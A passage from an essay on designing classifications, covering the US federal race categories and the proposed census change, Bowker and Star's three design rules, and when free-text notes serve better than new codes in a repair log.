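The White House Office of Management and Budget sets the racial categories that US federal agencies use. Its 1997 standard, which let people tick more than one race, counted people of Middle Eastern or North African origin as white. Many of them, and many Hispanic people, ticked "some other race" instead, as the news site Talking Points Memo explains in *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection*. When people from the same recognisable groups keep choosing the residual category, there is a strong argument for adding a new one.

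In March 2024 OMB (2024) made "Middle Eastern or North African" a category separate from white and combined the questions on race and ethnicity into one. *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?* (Meguerditchian, 2026) reports Pew Research Center estimates for 2024 that range from 3.1 to 5.2 million, depending on how researchers count ancestry, race and language. The new category would replace some of this guesswork with direct answers, though some people in the group would not tick the box.

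The new box would also lower the white total, perhaps by millions, even if the population had not changed. Statisticians could estimate the size of this break in the data by asking the same people both versions of the question. They would have to vary the order, since answering one version could affect the answer to the other.

The government has been slow to put the new standard into practice. In March 2026, OMB gave agencies another year, until 28 March 2027, to submit their plans for adopting it (OMB 2026). The agencies' surveys and forms must comply by 28 September 2029, according to NT Lakis, a law firm. The Census Bureau has dropped its plan for the new question.

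In September 2026 the Census Bureau proposed to stop asking about race in the ten-yearly census. Its *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) argues that the count should be "colorblind" and that questions about "immaterial personal characteristics, such as race" could distort it. The change was still a proposal in November, when MALDEF (2026), a Latino civil rights organisation that uses census figures in voting rights cases, objected that it would make Latinos less visible. KFF's *Proposed Changes to Demographic Data Collection in the Census* (2026) warns that it could hamper work on health inequalities.

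The proposal is consistent with OMB's *The 2024 Statistical Policy Directive No. 15*, which doesn't require any agency to collect such data and doesn't allow the categories to decide who is eligible for a federal programme. The second rule limits the harm a wrong label can do, unlike in South Africa, where a person's home and marriage depended on it. But under the proposal, the census would no longer count the people of each group in each area, and researchers would have to estimate these numbers from smaller surveys.

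### Three design rules

Bowker and Star end their book with three rules for people who design classifications.

Designers should accept that classifying involves trade-offs. A slightly vague term, such as "Cough Enhancement", can serve several groups that use the same categories for different purposes. But people disagree more about how to use a vague term, which makes their totals harder to compare.

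People who change categories should keep a record of who chose them and what the arguments were. Otherwise later users can mistake a limit of 200 diseases, which came from the size of a census sheet, for a fact about medicine. In the fault log, a few lines beside the new code would be enough to record who asked for it, when, which cases prompted it and which codes those cases came from. Anyone who later wondered why hardware faults had dropped by 15 per cent could look up the reason.

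Finally, designers should check for exclusions by looking at who ends up in the residual categories and who decides that they belong there. Bowker and Star accept that some things may be better left invisible. The academic who chose a harmless diagnosis for her insurance form had good reason to want a vague record, and nurses who fear that a manager will time their work have good reason too.

The rules come from case studies, and nobody seems to have compared classifications that follow them with similar ones that don't. The last two take so little effort that they are worth following anyway.

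### When to leave the categories alone

It is often better to keep the old categories and record the neglected feature in a free-text note. This makes sense when the feature is rare, matters in only one place or wouldn't change any decision. It also makes sense while a company is measuring whether a repair programme works, because a new code would spoil the comparison between before and after. Some work, such as reassurance, loses much of its meaning when recorded as a code.

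Notes keep the original wording, so people can later sort them into categories nobody had thought of when the notes were written. Sorting used to be slow, but language models can now do much of it, though somebody has to check a sample. Jaworski and Sutton used language models this way on company reports.

Notes have weaknesses too. They are useless if the hospital throws them away, and they leave out any heat the technician didn't notice. They also carry little weight in an argument about money. Bowker and colleagues quote John King's remark that "numbers beats no numbers every time", and nurses made a list partly for that reason.

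If it isn't clear which is better, the technician can try the category out in the notes first. For one summer, everyone who repairs a machine writes "hot" or "not hot" at the start of the note. The company has good reason to add a code or a tick box if 60 notes are marked "hot", but it can leave the log alone if only three are.
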